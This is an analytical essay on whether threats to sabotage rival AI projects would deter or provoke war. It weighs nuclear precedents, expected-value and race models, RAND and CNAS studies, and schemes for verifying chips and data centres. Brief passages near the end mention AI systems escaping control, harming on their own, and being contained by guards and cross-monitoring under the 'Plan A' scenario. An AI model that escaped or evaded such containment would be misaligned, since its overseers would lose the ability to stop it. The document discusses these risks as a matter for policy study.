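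The strategist Matthew Kroenig, quoted in The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem*, argues that bombing deters other leaders, who must now expect a devastating confrontation with the United States if they start an illegal weapons programme. The article itself rejects the idea that bombing is a promising form of arms control. Kroenig may be right about some governments, but others could notice that North Korea completed its nuclear weapons and has not been bombed.

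On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, so the June strikes had given them about eight months. The new war's effect on the nuclear programme is hard to isolate because the war was much broader than a raid on nuclear plants. Bombing that also hits industry, air defences and the government would slow the rebuilding of almost anything. Iran hit back across the Gulf, including at Amazon's data centres. Iraq worked in secret for a decade after the single raid on Osirak, but the attackers returned to Iran before it could finish. Any plan to hold back a rival's AI by force would probably look more like the attacks on Iran than those on Osirak or Syria.

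### What the statistics can and can't settle

Individual cases are easy to argue over, so Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for patterns across all of them. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons were targeted. They include Allied attacks on the heavy water plant in Norway that supplied Germany's wartime research, an Iranian raid on Osirak in 1980, several Iraqi attacks on Iran's reactor at Bushehr, and American bombing of Iraq in 1991.

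Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, study when states attack nuclear programmes. Their data cover every case from 1941 to 2000 in which one country struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, including American plans against China. They expected attacks to be more likely against a country that the attacker had recently fought, that was highly autocratic, or whose foreign policy conflicted with the attacker's. The results mostly support this. The estimated effect of violent conflict is 2.845, nearly three times its standard error of 1.006, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Other researchers later reran the original code on the original data and got the same figure, which rules out a calculation error but adds no new cases.

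More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seems to deter attackers. They find that states will accept substantial harm to themselves if they think a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them. This supports the claim that fear drives preventive attacks, and someone who expects China to sabotage American AI might cite it as evidence. But the targets in these data did not have nuclear weapons, so the retaliation attackers risked was conventional. The finding can't show that fear would outweigh the risk of nuclear war.

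A companion study found that attacks delayed nuclear programmes in some cases but not in others. It counts only force that a state authorised against facilities linked to a weapons programme, with the intention of delaying a bomb, and it includes raids during wars already under way. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), by the same two authors, applied both studies to Iran thirteen years before Israel and the United States bombed it.

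Statistics on the success of these attacks are unreliable because there are few cases, and several come from the same war, so they aren't independent. The attackers also didn't choose targets at random. They tended to attack when they knew where the facilities were and thought the other country couldn't retaliate strongly, and they didn't attack China. The average success of past attacks is therefore probably higher than one should expect from an attack on a great power. But attackers may also pick the most determined opponents, who would recover fastest, and that would lower the average.

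### How far the analogy holds for AI

The largest difference is that the countries leading in AI have nuclear weapons. There is hardly any precedent for attacking a nuclear power's strategic programme. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but an American-led coalition was already bombing Iraq in the Gulf War. In 1969 Soviet diplomats asked American officials how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. China had had nuclear weapons for five years, and the Soviet Union did not attack. LeMay thought it unrealistic to bomb China even before it had a nuclear weapon, so an attack on American or Chinese data centres today should look much worse to a cautious general.

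Most AI projects also belong to companies. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, notes that this leaves American laboratories and their staff outside secure government sites, which makes them easier to spy on and sabotage. A rival may also doubt whether the United States would treat an attack on a company as an attack on itself. Both points make sabotage more tempting. But a commercial AI project resembles Osirak in that its government may not have decided to seek superintelligence. An attack could persuade that government to take over the laboratories and start the programme the attacker feared.

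Nuclear programmes are easier to see than AI development, but analysts have still misjudged them. Rehman points out that American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and some senior officials still didn't believe it. Nothing comparable would reveal that an AI had begun to improve itself. The American mistake about Chinese uranium involved huge industrial plants built for one purpose, which are much easier to interpret than a data centre.

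Estimated rebuilding times for the two technologies overlap. Robert Johnson's estimate that China would need four or five years to rebuild is near the top of the one-to-five-year range that a detailed model gives for recovery from extensive strikes on AI compute. But an attacker could threaten a nuclear programme in its early stages with only a few strikes. France never replaced the Osirak reactor, and Iraq had to find another route to a bomb. An AI developer may be able to replace lost chips from existing orders, so the closest equivalent to a reactor is a chip factory.

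No attack on a nuclear programme has destroyed the target's knowledge. Iraq's scientists survived the Osirak strike and then worked in secret, and Johnson expected China's scientists to do the same if attacked. Israel tried to address this in Iran by killing scientists, but a programme that has trained thousands of people can replace some of them. Knowledge alone is also more useful to an AI developer than to a bomb-maker. A bomb-maker still needs uranium or plutonium, which takes years to produce, while an AI developer with saved weights and code needs only chips. Many AI methods are also available in published papers.

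## Would the threat of attack keep the peace or start a war?

Governments have tended to attack nuclear programmes when they were frightened and thought they could avoid serious consequences. Threatening to attack an AI project might persuade a rival to hold back, as supporters of MAIM hope. The threat might also convince the rival that an attack is coming, leading it to hide its work, speed up, or strike first. The outcome depends heavily on what each government believes about AI.

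### The arithmetic of preventive war

Suppose a government thinks there is a chance *q* that a rival's project will give the rival a decisive advantage, and that this would do the government harm worth *L*. If it does nothing, it expects to lose *qL*. If it attacks, it pays the cost of war, *C*, and still suffers *L* if the project was dangerous and the strike fails. Where *s* is the chance that a strike would stop a dangerous project, the expected loss from attacking is *C* + *q*(1 − *s*)*L*. Attacking is therefore the better choice if

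*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

In an invented example, *s* = 0.4, *L* = 100 and *C* = 20. If leaders put *q* at 0.3, a strike averts an expected loss of 12 at a cost of 20, so they hold back. If a briefing persuades them that *q* is 0.6, the same strike averts an expected loss of 24, so they attack. The rival's project, the weapons and the cost of war are the same in both cases, and only the leaders' estimate of *q* has changed.

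Such opinions can change quickly, because nobody has built superintelligence and there is no record from which to estimate *q*. They can also be wrong. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) notes that American officials did not know how far German atomic research had progressed during the Second World War. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the subject seriously, said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

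The values of *s* and *C* matter too. If *s* is only 0.2, leaders would have to be certain of the danger just to break even. Against a nuclear power, *C* includes the risk of nuclear war. If the harm from a limited fight is 5 and the harm from a nuclear war is 500, a 3% chance of nuclear war brings *C* to 20. A 7% chance brings it to 40, the most harm a strike with *s* = 0.4 could avert even if the danger were certain. The risk of nuclear war is a large part of why bombing a reactor near Baghdad was so much more tempting than bombing a data centre in Texas would be.

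The inequality compares attacking now with never attacking, but a government can also wait. With *q* at 0.6, attacking today is worth 24 − 20 = 4. Suppose spies could tell for certain in a year whether the project was dangerous. The government would then attack only if it was, so waiting would be worth 0.6 × (100*s′* − 20), where *s′* is the chance that a strike would still work then. Waiting is better if *s′* is above about 27%. Real spies would be less reliable, which makes waiting less attractive, and a fast intelligence recursion might reduce *s′* to almost nothing.

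Leaders may attack early because they expect to lose the ability to attack later, even if they aren't sure that an AI project is dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe that suggests something similar. In that model, when a weaker state is arming, a stronger state's estimate of how long the work will take predicts preventive war better than the arming itself.

### Before and after the finish line

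In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that RAND later published in revised form, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether states might be tempted to go to war over AGI. They don't assess whether AGI will arrive, only the political consequences if it does. They set out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely, apply them to AGI, and work through three scenarios in which pressure to attack might lead to war.

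They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop somebody else from getting a monopoly. Most of the argument about MAIM concerns the second kind, in which a country that is behind attacks the leader.

The inequality suggests why the first kind may be more likely. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and roughly what it can do, so it is less likely to dismiss a rival's project as science fiction. Its AI may also help it plan a strike and defend against retaliation, which would raise *s* and lower *C*. If *s* were 0.8 and *C* were 10, it would attack once it put *q* above 12.5%, whereas the country that was behind, with *s* at 0.4 and *C* at 20, would need to put *q* above 50%.

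This is a problem for the strategy of winning the race. A country that won would have followers months behind it, copying its methods or trying to steal its models. Export controls would delay them for a while, but then the winner would have to either accept losing its monopoly or use force to keep it. An American government that entered the race with no intention of attacking anyone might change its mind once it had a monopoly to protect.

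MAIM would avoid this if it worked, since no country would get a monopoly. If it failed, the winner would hold a monopoly and would have just learned that its rivals were willing to attack it.

RAND found that the odds of an attack depend on what leaders believe. In his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark writes that this is awkward for people who work on AI policy, who usually want officials to understand how powerful AI may become, because officials who believe in powerful AI are also the most likely to consider attacking a rival's project. Clark says most people would think it crazy to keep officials uninformed, but he isn't certain they're right.

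Informing officials still seems better, if it happens early. They will hear the alarming claims anyway, because AI companies advertise their ambitions, and a government that took superintelligence seriously only in the last months would have little time to try anything but force. Officials should also hear the reasons to doubt those claims. Delaney, for example, expects that even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise nuclear weapons before rivals noticed and intervened. An official who accepts that will estimate a lower *q* and have less reason to attack.

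### A race in which luck matters

A threat of attack could also affect how carefully developers work. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model to two states whose success depends partly on luck.

As in that model, each state draws a research capability *x* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s*, which here is not the chance of a successful strike. Its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. State *i* beats state *j* with probability

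*e*^(*mk*ᵢ) / (*e*^(*mk*ᵢ) + *e*^(*mk*ⱼ)).

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. At *m* = 0 the result is a coin toss, and as *m* grows the better performer becomes almost certain to win. The winner's technology still works with probability *s*, and the payoffs are unchanged, though η now stands for enmity.

If neither state knows even its own capability, both choose

*s* = μ / (2η[*F*(μ) − *F*(0)]),

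or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The term in square brackets is the chance that a state's capability, once luck has been added or subtracted, still falls between 0 and μ. Without luck it equals 1. The more luck matters, the smaller it gets and the more safety the states choose, because cutting corners does less to improve their chances.

The states behave differently if both know that they are equally capable. Let η = 1, and suppose one state cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4, and a win is worth *s*, so it gains *sm*ε/4. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has raised the chance of disaster by ε, so it loses ε/2. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = 2/*m*. With μ = 1 and η = 1, the two formulas give these risks:

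| Decisiveness, *m* | Chance that a performance lead of 0.2 wins | Risk of disaster if neither knows any capability | Risk of disaster if both know they are level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 12% | 33% |
| 5 | 73% | 31% | 60% |
| 10 | 88% | 42% | 80% |
| No luck | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Knowing about a rival can also make a race safer. At *m* = 5, two states that know they are level run a 60% risk of disaster. The risk falls to about 47% if they know that one is ahead in capability by 0.5, and to about 17% if it is ahead by 1. The leader can then be careful, and the other state, though still reckless, seldom wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that these two effects work in opposite directions. When each state knows its own capability, revealing the rival's as well reduces the overall risk unless the race is highly decisive.

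They also consider races in which the loser's work can cause the disaster too. These races become more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more compared with the winner's, because the states share the benefits of safety and each is tempted to leave the precautions to the other.

The model doesn't include attacks, but it suggests how sabotage could backfire. Suppose Chinese hackers set back an American project that was ahead by 0.5, so that the two countries were level and knew it. If the race continued, the risk of disaster at *m* = 5 would rise from 47% to 60%, because competitors take more risks in a closer race. Sabotage would help if it led both sides to stop, or gave researchers time to make AI safer.

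### What players do in crisis games

Governments can't test their reactions to a real AGI crisis in advance, so researchers ask people to act one out. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of such simulations with policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners.

In RAND's Infinite Potential series, players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of the president's most senior security officials. According to RAND, they have to recommend a response for the American government, in a discussion led by the player acting as national security adviser. Each scenario is an immediate crisis that is also a sign of where AI may be heading. Girven, who works on the series, names Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency among the scenarios. He compares the games to the feedback that keeps a machine under control, since they let officials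 discover their mistakes before a real crisis.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), an after-action report, provides the most relevant result. In its Two Moonshots scenario, players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted more aggressive responses. The inequality predicts this, since such players would have a higher *q*. But the result doesn't prove that the belief caused the aggression, because people who are already hawkish may be more inclined to believe that a rival is about to win.

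The players also all advise the same government, so the games can show what Americans might recommend but not how China would respond. They face no real consequences if their advice is bad. In Abecassis's smaller exercises, which had American and Chinese teams, secret sabotage was common. It would be useful to know whether teams that announced a threat in advance attacked more or less often than teams that didn't.

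### The CNAS report and its headlines

On 27 August 2026, CNAS published Jacob Stokes's study of how AGI might affect the rivalry between the United States and China. Most of its nine recommendations are about preparation. Stokes wants the US government to track the inputs to AGI and set performance thresholds for frontier systems, to keep American resources and technology out of China's AI development, and to open diplomatic channels on AI with allies and China. He also wants the government to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China develops it first.

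None of the nine recommends bombing. The closest is the exercise on intervening to stop China. But Stokes discusses harsher options. Wilkins quotes him as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". He also quotes a passage on how a state that had fallen behind might sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltrating its facilities or by a cyberattack, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

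The headlines were more dramatic. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) is fair in that Stokes does want officials to think about strikes, but it picks out the most extreme of several options. The article's subtitle mentions espionage and cyber options instead. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) went further. Its headline, *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), says that an American think tank has proposed attacking Chinese data centres and calls this extremely reckless. The article accuses CNAS of using a technology that doesn't yet exist as a reason to attack Chinese civilian infrastructure.

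Within eight days, a recommendation to hold an exercise reached Chinese readers as a proposal to attack. Chinese officials can presumably read the original, but the episode shows how easily one country's contingency planning can look like a plan of attack to another. A government that publicly threatened to sabotage its rivals, as MAIM requires, would give those rivals much more reason for alarm.

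Stokes said at an online event in early September that agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. That could make war less likely, because officials who had to define in advance what would count as proof might find that their spies could never supply it. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how someone might use them in the future.

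Some of Stokes's own conclusions also weigh against a strike. He argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate the others, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be impossible. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the guiding goal of China's AI community, and may never be. Both points imply a low *q*. If China did get AGI first, Burdette and Demelash's finding suggests that Washington should worry at least as much about China attacking to protect its monopoly as about whether to launch its own attack.

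### The case against the threat

RAND published an early and influential criticism of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), in the same month as the proposal. Mazarr restates the criticism in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He calls MAIM compelling and useful for starting the debate, but thinks it would be profoundly destabilising.

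He doesn't find the threat credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection is strong against missile strikes but weaker against hacking or an attack on the few factories that make the best chips. Those methods have their own limits, though, and a threat of only the milder steps on the escalation ladder may not frighten anyone enough to stop.

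Mazarr also points out that a country could escape the threat by building a superintelligence before it is attacked, since the superintelligence might let it block any later strike. The threat therefore gives the country a reason to rush. Suppose a project needs twelve months, including four months of safety tests, and a rival needs nine months to notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out. If the developers skip the tests, they finish in eight months, before the rival can act, so the threat makes the project less safe without stopping it.

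Rehman and colleagues consider a mistaken attack the most serious problem. Neither side would have reliable intelligence or an obvious threshold to watch, so each would scrutinise the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". They fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Even a small chance of error adds up over time. If each of two countries had a 2% chance every year of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one and attacking it, the chance of at least one attack would be about 18% over five years and 33% over ten.

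Hendrycks and Khoja reply that agreed rules would reduce such dangers. That might be true of a mistaken cyberattack if both sides had discussed the ladder in advance. But a government that has publicly promised to act when a rival crosses a line has a reputation to protect, so it may feel obliged to attack on evidence it would otherwise have considered too weak.

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could strike first without facing retaliation, whereas under MAIM each side would have to keep the other's AI vulnerable to a first strike.

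The exposure that makes a developer take the threat seriously also makes a real attack more tempting. If that exposure doubled *s* from 0.4 to 0.8, then by the inequality, a rival that would have attacked only if it put *q* above 50% would now attack at anything above 25%.

### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

1. Restraint and reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and the United States would avoid using new AI abilities to subjugate others.
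2. Intelligence. The United States would learn as much as it could about AI in China and elsewhere, and get better at detecting misuse and loss of control and at tracing attacks to their source.
3. Staying level. It would keep investing in AI, both in building models and in putting them to use, so that it never fell decisively behind.
4. Resilience. It would disperse, hide, harden and defend its AI facilities. It would also strengthen power supplies and other infrastructure, improve cybersecurity and disaster recovery, and prepare the public for disruption. Mazarr considers this the most important part.

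Staying level and showing restraint would lower a frightened government's *q*. Hardening would lower *s*, and a society that could withstand attacks would have a lower *L*. A guaranteed ability to retaliate would raise the attacker's *C*. No single measure would need a large effect. If leaders started at *q* = 0.6, *s* = 0.4 and *L* = 100, and each of the three fell by a fifth, the expected gain from attacking would drop from 24 to about 12, well below the cost of 20.

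But getting there could be dangerous. A country that sees its rival start to harden data centres knows that a strike is becoming less likely to succeed. In the earlier example, it should attack at once if it expects its chance of success to drop from 40% to below about 27% within a year. Promises of restraint might help during that period, but Mazarr admits that the two countries don't trust each other enough for promises alone to solve the problem. It would be safer for both to harden gradually and at about the same time, so that neither had reason to fear a sudden drop in its chance of a successful strike.

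His plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, unevenly across different fields. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories would still have to make things, so he doesn't expect a moment when one country could impose its will on everyone. He expects a series of smaller dangers instead, such as an AI-designed disease, an attack on infrastructure, or AI systems that cause harm on their own. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was of the last kind. He also reports that neither government seems to expect a sudden leap. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

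Mazarr wants the United States to stay level with its rivals and to know as much as possible about them. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states take the greatest risks under those conditions if the race is decisive, meaning that a small lead strongly affects who wins. When *m*, the measure of decisiveness, is 10, two states that know they are level have an 80% risk of disaster. When *m* is 2 or less, they choose complete safety because a small lead hardly affects the outcome. If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, the race will not be very decisive and his plan looks sensible. If AI takes over AI research and a few months' lead becomes overwhelming, his plan would give two well-informed, evenly matched rivals a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up since late 2025 makes that second possibility harder to dismiss, though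 it doesn't show that a small lead would be decisive.

Frelinger and Mueller propose a more modest strategy, which they call AGI Rideout. They want the United States to be able to survive whatever happens and keep its options open for as long as possible, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Like Mazarr, they take inspiration from the developments that made the superpowers' nuclear rivalry more stable. They think states would race all-out if they expected the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A country that could ride out a rival's success would have less reason to expect that, and so less reason to race or attack.

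The main attraction of Rideout is that the United States could start alone, without trusting China or waiting for a treaty. Much of the work would be useful even if AGI never arrived. Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), likewise argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a country's strategy for competing in AI.

The two plans are a better answer than MAIM to the fear that a rival will use AI to dominate everyone else, but only if resilience can keep up with the rival's AI, which it may not. Hardening a power grid takes years, and a much more capable AI might find weaknesses that nobody had thought of. Rideout includes work on countering an enemy's AI-enabled weapons partly for this reason, but nobody can build defences against a weapon that no one has imagined. A government that still believed a rival could gain a sudden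 and total advantage would remain tempted to strike.

Both plans do much less about the fear that a developer will lose control of its AI. Mazarr includes work on alignment and control, and wants governments to detect any loss of control early. Rideout would not restrict the pace of development. Hardening could make an accident worse, because the walls, backups and dispersed sites that protect against sabotage would also make an escaped AI harder to shut down. Other countries would know that a dangerous project existed but would have no way to stop it unless its government let them help.

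## Can regulation and agreement do the work instead?

If two governments could agree on limits and check that both were keeping them, they would have less reason to threaten each other's data centres or to put their own underground. The usual objection is that one of them would sign and then cheat. The temptation to cheat depends largely on how dangerous the governments think a race would be.

### How much danger makes restraint worthwhile

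Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing to superintelligence and holding back. Each values winning alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3, both racing at 2, and falling behind at 1. If either races, there is a chance *r* of a catastrophe, which both value at 0.

If China holds back, America gets 3 by also holding back and can expect 4(1 − *r*) by racing, which is more than 3 only if *r* is below 25%. Below that level, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Above 25%, a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race.

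Mutual racing stays stable too, however great the danger. If China races, America's expected payoff is 2(1 − *r*) if it also races and only 1 − *r* if it holds back. In this game, China has already created the risk, so American restraint wouldn't reduce it and would only leave America behind if the catastrophe didn't happen.

When *r* is above 25%, holding back is the better choice for a government only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than (1 − *r*)/(3*r*). At *r* = 30% that threshold is 78%, and neither government is likely to be that confident in the other.

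Inspections make an agreement easier to sustain. If a government catches its rival cheating early enough, it can join the race, and each side gets 2(1 − *r*). Otherwise, the cheat gets 4(1 − *r*) and the other government gets 1 − *r*. The last column assumes that inspectors catch half of all cheats in time.

| Risk of catastrophe, *r* | Value of racing against a restrained rival, without inspections | Confidence needed to hold back, without inspections | Confidence needed, with inspections |
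|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | No confidence is enough | 60% |
| 20% | 3.2 | No confidence is enough | 40% |
| 30% | 2.8 | 78% | 28% |
| 40% | 2.4 | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 33% | 14% |

If inspectors caught more than half of all violations in time, mutual restraint would be stable even between governments that saw no danger in racing. But if a lead of a few months is decisive, inspectors may have to catch a violation within weeks.

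The two governments may also disagree about *r*. If Beijing put it at 40% and Washington at 10%, then without inspections Washington would race, and Beijing, expecting that, would race too. Alarm about AI makes restraint easier when governments fear losing control, because that raises *r*, but harder when they fear a rival's dominance, because falling behind then looks worse. If falling behind were worth 0 instead of 1, the confidence needed at *r* = 40% would rise from 50% to 67%.

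### Two models from RAND

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a similar game, in which restraint means going carefully rather than stopping. Two countries are racing to develop AGI, and one of them is certain to succeed. The first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either rushes, both lose *c* because of the extra danger. A careful country whose rival rushes has a chance *x*, less than half, of arriving first.

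Rushing against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by rushing but loses *c*. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, mutual care is stable, though so is mutual rushing. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2, the gain is 2.4, so mutual care would be stable if *c* were 3 but not if it were 2. If the winner shared enough of the benefits to raise *B* to 5, the gain would fall to 1.5, and mutual care would be stable even with *c* at 2. Sharing the benefits can therefore make mutual care stable, as can persuading a government that the danger is greater than it thought.

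In a second version, the countries choose again in every round, and AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability *p*. Meanwhile they earn ordinary profits from AI: *C* each if both are careful, and *F* for a country that rushes alone. Mutual care is stable if

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

In the example with *B* = 2 and *c* = 2, careful development has to earn only about 0.04 more per round than rushing alone when AGI is far off (*p* = 0.9), but 3.6 more when AGI is close (*p* = 0.1). An agreement that held for years might therefore break down just before it was most needed. But if *c* is 3, the second bracket is negative and the effect reverses. Restraint then becomes easier as AGI approaches, because the ordinary profits that might tempt a country to rush count for less.

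Abraham and colleagues also consider a threat to rush in every later round if the other side rushes once. This can keep both countries careful if AGI is probably many rounds away and mutual care earns more than mutual rushing. The threat fails if a country's first rush succeeds, because the game is then over, or if nobody notices the cheating. Abraham and colleagues conclude that governments will have reason to accelerate until they can share information and verify each other's commitments. Their model gives both countries the same information and the same beliefs about the danger, assumptions that favor cooperation.

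*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, starts from a more pessimistic game. Cooperation would bring America and China the highest growth, but the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, think repeated play could help. In Root's game, both countries would prefer to escape the mutual sabotage that supporters of MAIM hope to turn into a stable system.

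Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding dangers that build up over time and threaten both sides, such as misuse or misaligned AI. Abraham and colleagues agree with him on this. A danger that a country can't avoid by winning makes an agreement possible, but only if both governments believe the danger is real.

### What inspectors could check

Most proposals for verification start with chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two of the main reasons. Frontier training needs enormous computing power, which roughly doubled every six months over the previous decade, and large clusters of hardware are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

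Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres were doing only what their owners declared, and also look for chips that nobody had declared. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design for the known sites that doesn't require either country to trust the other's chips. In outline:

1. Devices on the network cables copy the data that passes through.
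2. The owner commits to a record of the work, using digital fingerprints that would reveal any later change.
3. Inspectors choose some of the records at random.
4. Computers with no outside connection repeat that work and compare the results with the fingerprints.
5. Simple, separate devices control what information leaves the room, so the inspectors don't carry off trade secrets.

Random checks can take little work. If a developer hid forbidden work in 1% of its records, inspectors who re-ran 300 records chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false record. If it hid the work in 0.1% of them, inspectors would need to re-run about 3,000 for the same chance.

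In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that tapping the cables between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the site, or under $3 million for a $30 billion campus. But during a training run, chips exchange most of their data over cables inside the building, which carry far more data and are harder to tap. Taps on the external cables would therefore reveal much less about the run.

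Undeclared chips are a harder problem. Inspectors can trace many of them through factory and sales records, because few companies make the best chips. Chips could also use a secret key to report their location, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the report. Searching for hidden buildings looks less promising, since developers can increasingly train a model across many small linked sites.

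*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is fairly optimistic, despite its deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It concludes that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and could probably check rules on training and use in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to build and install special equipment. That would have been soon enough on the timelines of a decade ago. But if the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the equipment could arrive too late to prevent it.

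Monitoring would still have limits. Inspectors could not use a network tap to detect an idea worked out on paper or to predict what a new model will be able to do. Governments would also be reluctant to let a rival's inspectors into a military data centre. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might help to monitor arms control agreements, although both sides would first have to trust it.

Better algorithms gradually weaken any limit on compute. If a treaty capped the size of training runs while methods became three times as efficient every year, then after five years a legal run could achieve what would have taken a run 243 times larger when the treaty was signed. To hold capability steady, governments would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year, and each cut would bring more companies and universities under inspection. MIRI's draft treaty therefore bans some research as well as large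 training runs. The research ban addresses the cause, but checking for banned research is much harder than counting chips.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. Early that year a committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department, with a panel of experts under David Lilienthal, concluded that inspectors alone could never be sure that a country wasn't diverting uranium from power stations to bombs. It proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants itself. A country that opened its own uranium mine would then have broken the rules, whatever it claimed to be doing with the uranium, and outsiders could have seen the violation. David Abecassis would similarly draw the line for AI at something outsiders can see, which is making or gathering chips.

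Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, made it stricter. Violators would face certain punishment, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it. America would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and set up controls afterwards. The Soviet government also refused to give up its veto or let foreigners run its industry. In December a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

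The order mattered because either version left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have shown outsiders its mines and factories while America still had the only bombs, and American planners would have learned from those visits what to hit. Under Gromyko's plan, America would have disarmed before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not arming. Even after either plan was complete, Americans would have known how to build a bomb and the Russians might not have. Mutual restraint was therefore worth less to Stalin than to Truman, whereas the simple game gives both countries a payoff of 3.

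Stalin may never have intended to agree. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his scientists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946, days before the commission voted. Historians still disagree about whether a more generous offer could have succeeded. Later agreements were narrower and stayed closer to what each side could check. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests because the nuclear powers negotiating it could not agree on inspections.

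AI raises the same timing problem, and America is again ahead. But China already has both nuclear weapons and advanced AI, so it should fear a temporary disadvantage less than Stalin did.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for an AI agreement is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A". The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

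Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by one of the scenario's contributors, explains how the agreement would work between governments that each expect the other to cheat:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, with inspectors from both sides in the factories.
2. They trace existing chips through electricity use and customer records. The AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5%.
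3. They move all these chips to licensed data centres that both sides can audit.

Companies would keep developing and selling AI in these data centres, under a capability limit that both countries raised together. In the mid-2030s, development would stop at AI about as capable as the best human minds. These systems might not be trustworthy, so guards, searches and slow network connections would keep them from escaping, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them. People would use the systems to work on alignment. Once governments were certain that alignment had been solved, they would let aligned AI control the most serious decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, while people continued to make ordinary policy.

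The agreement is meant to be temporary, partly because inspectors would miss some chips. If 1.5% of a country's compute stayed hidden and better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every year, the hidden chips would match the country's entire original stock after about six years. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which is plausible if a small staff with few chips also found better methods more slowly. The blog post adds that arms control rarely lasts, citing New START, the nuclear treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026.

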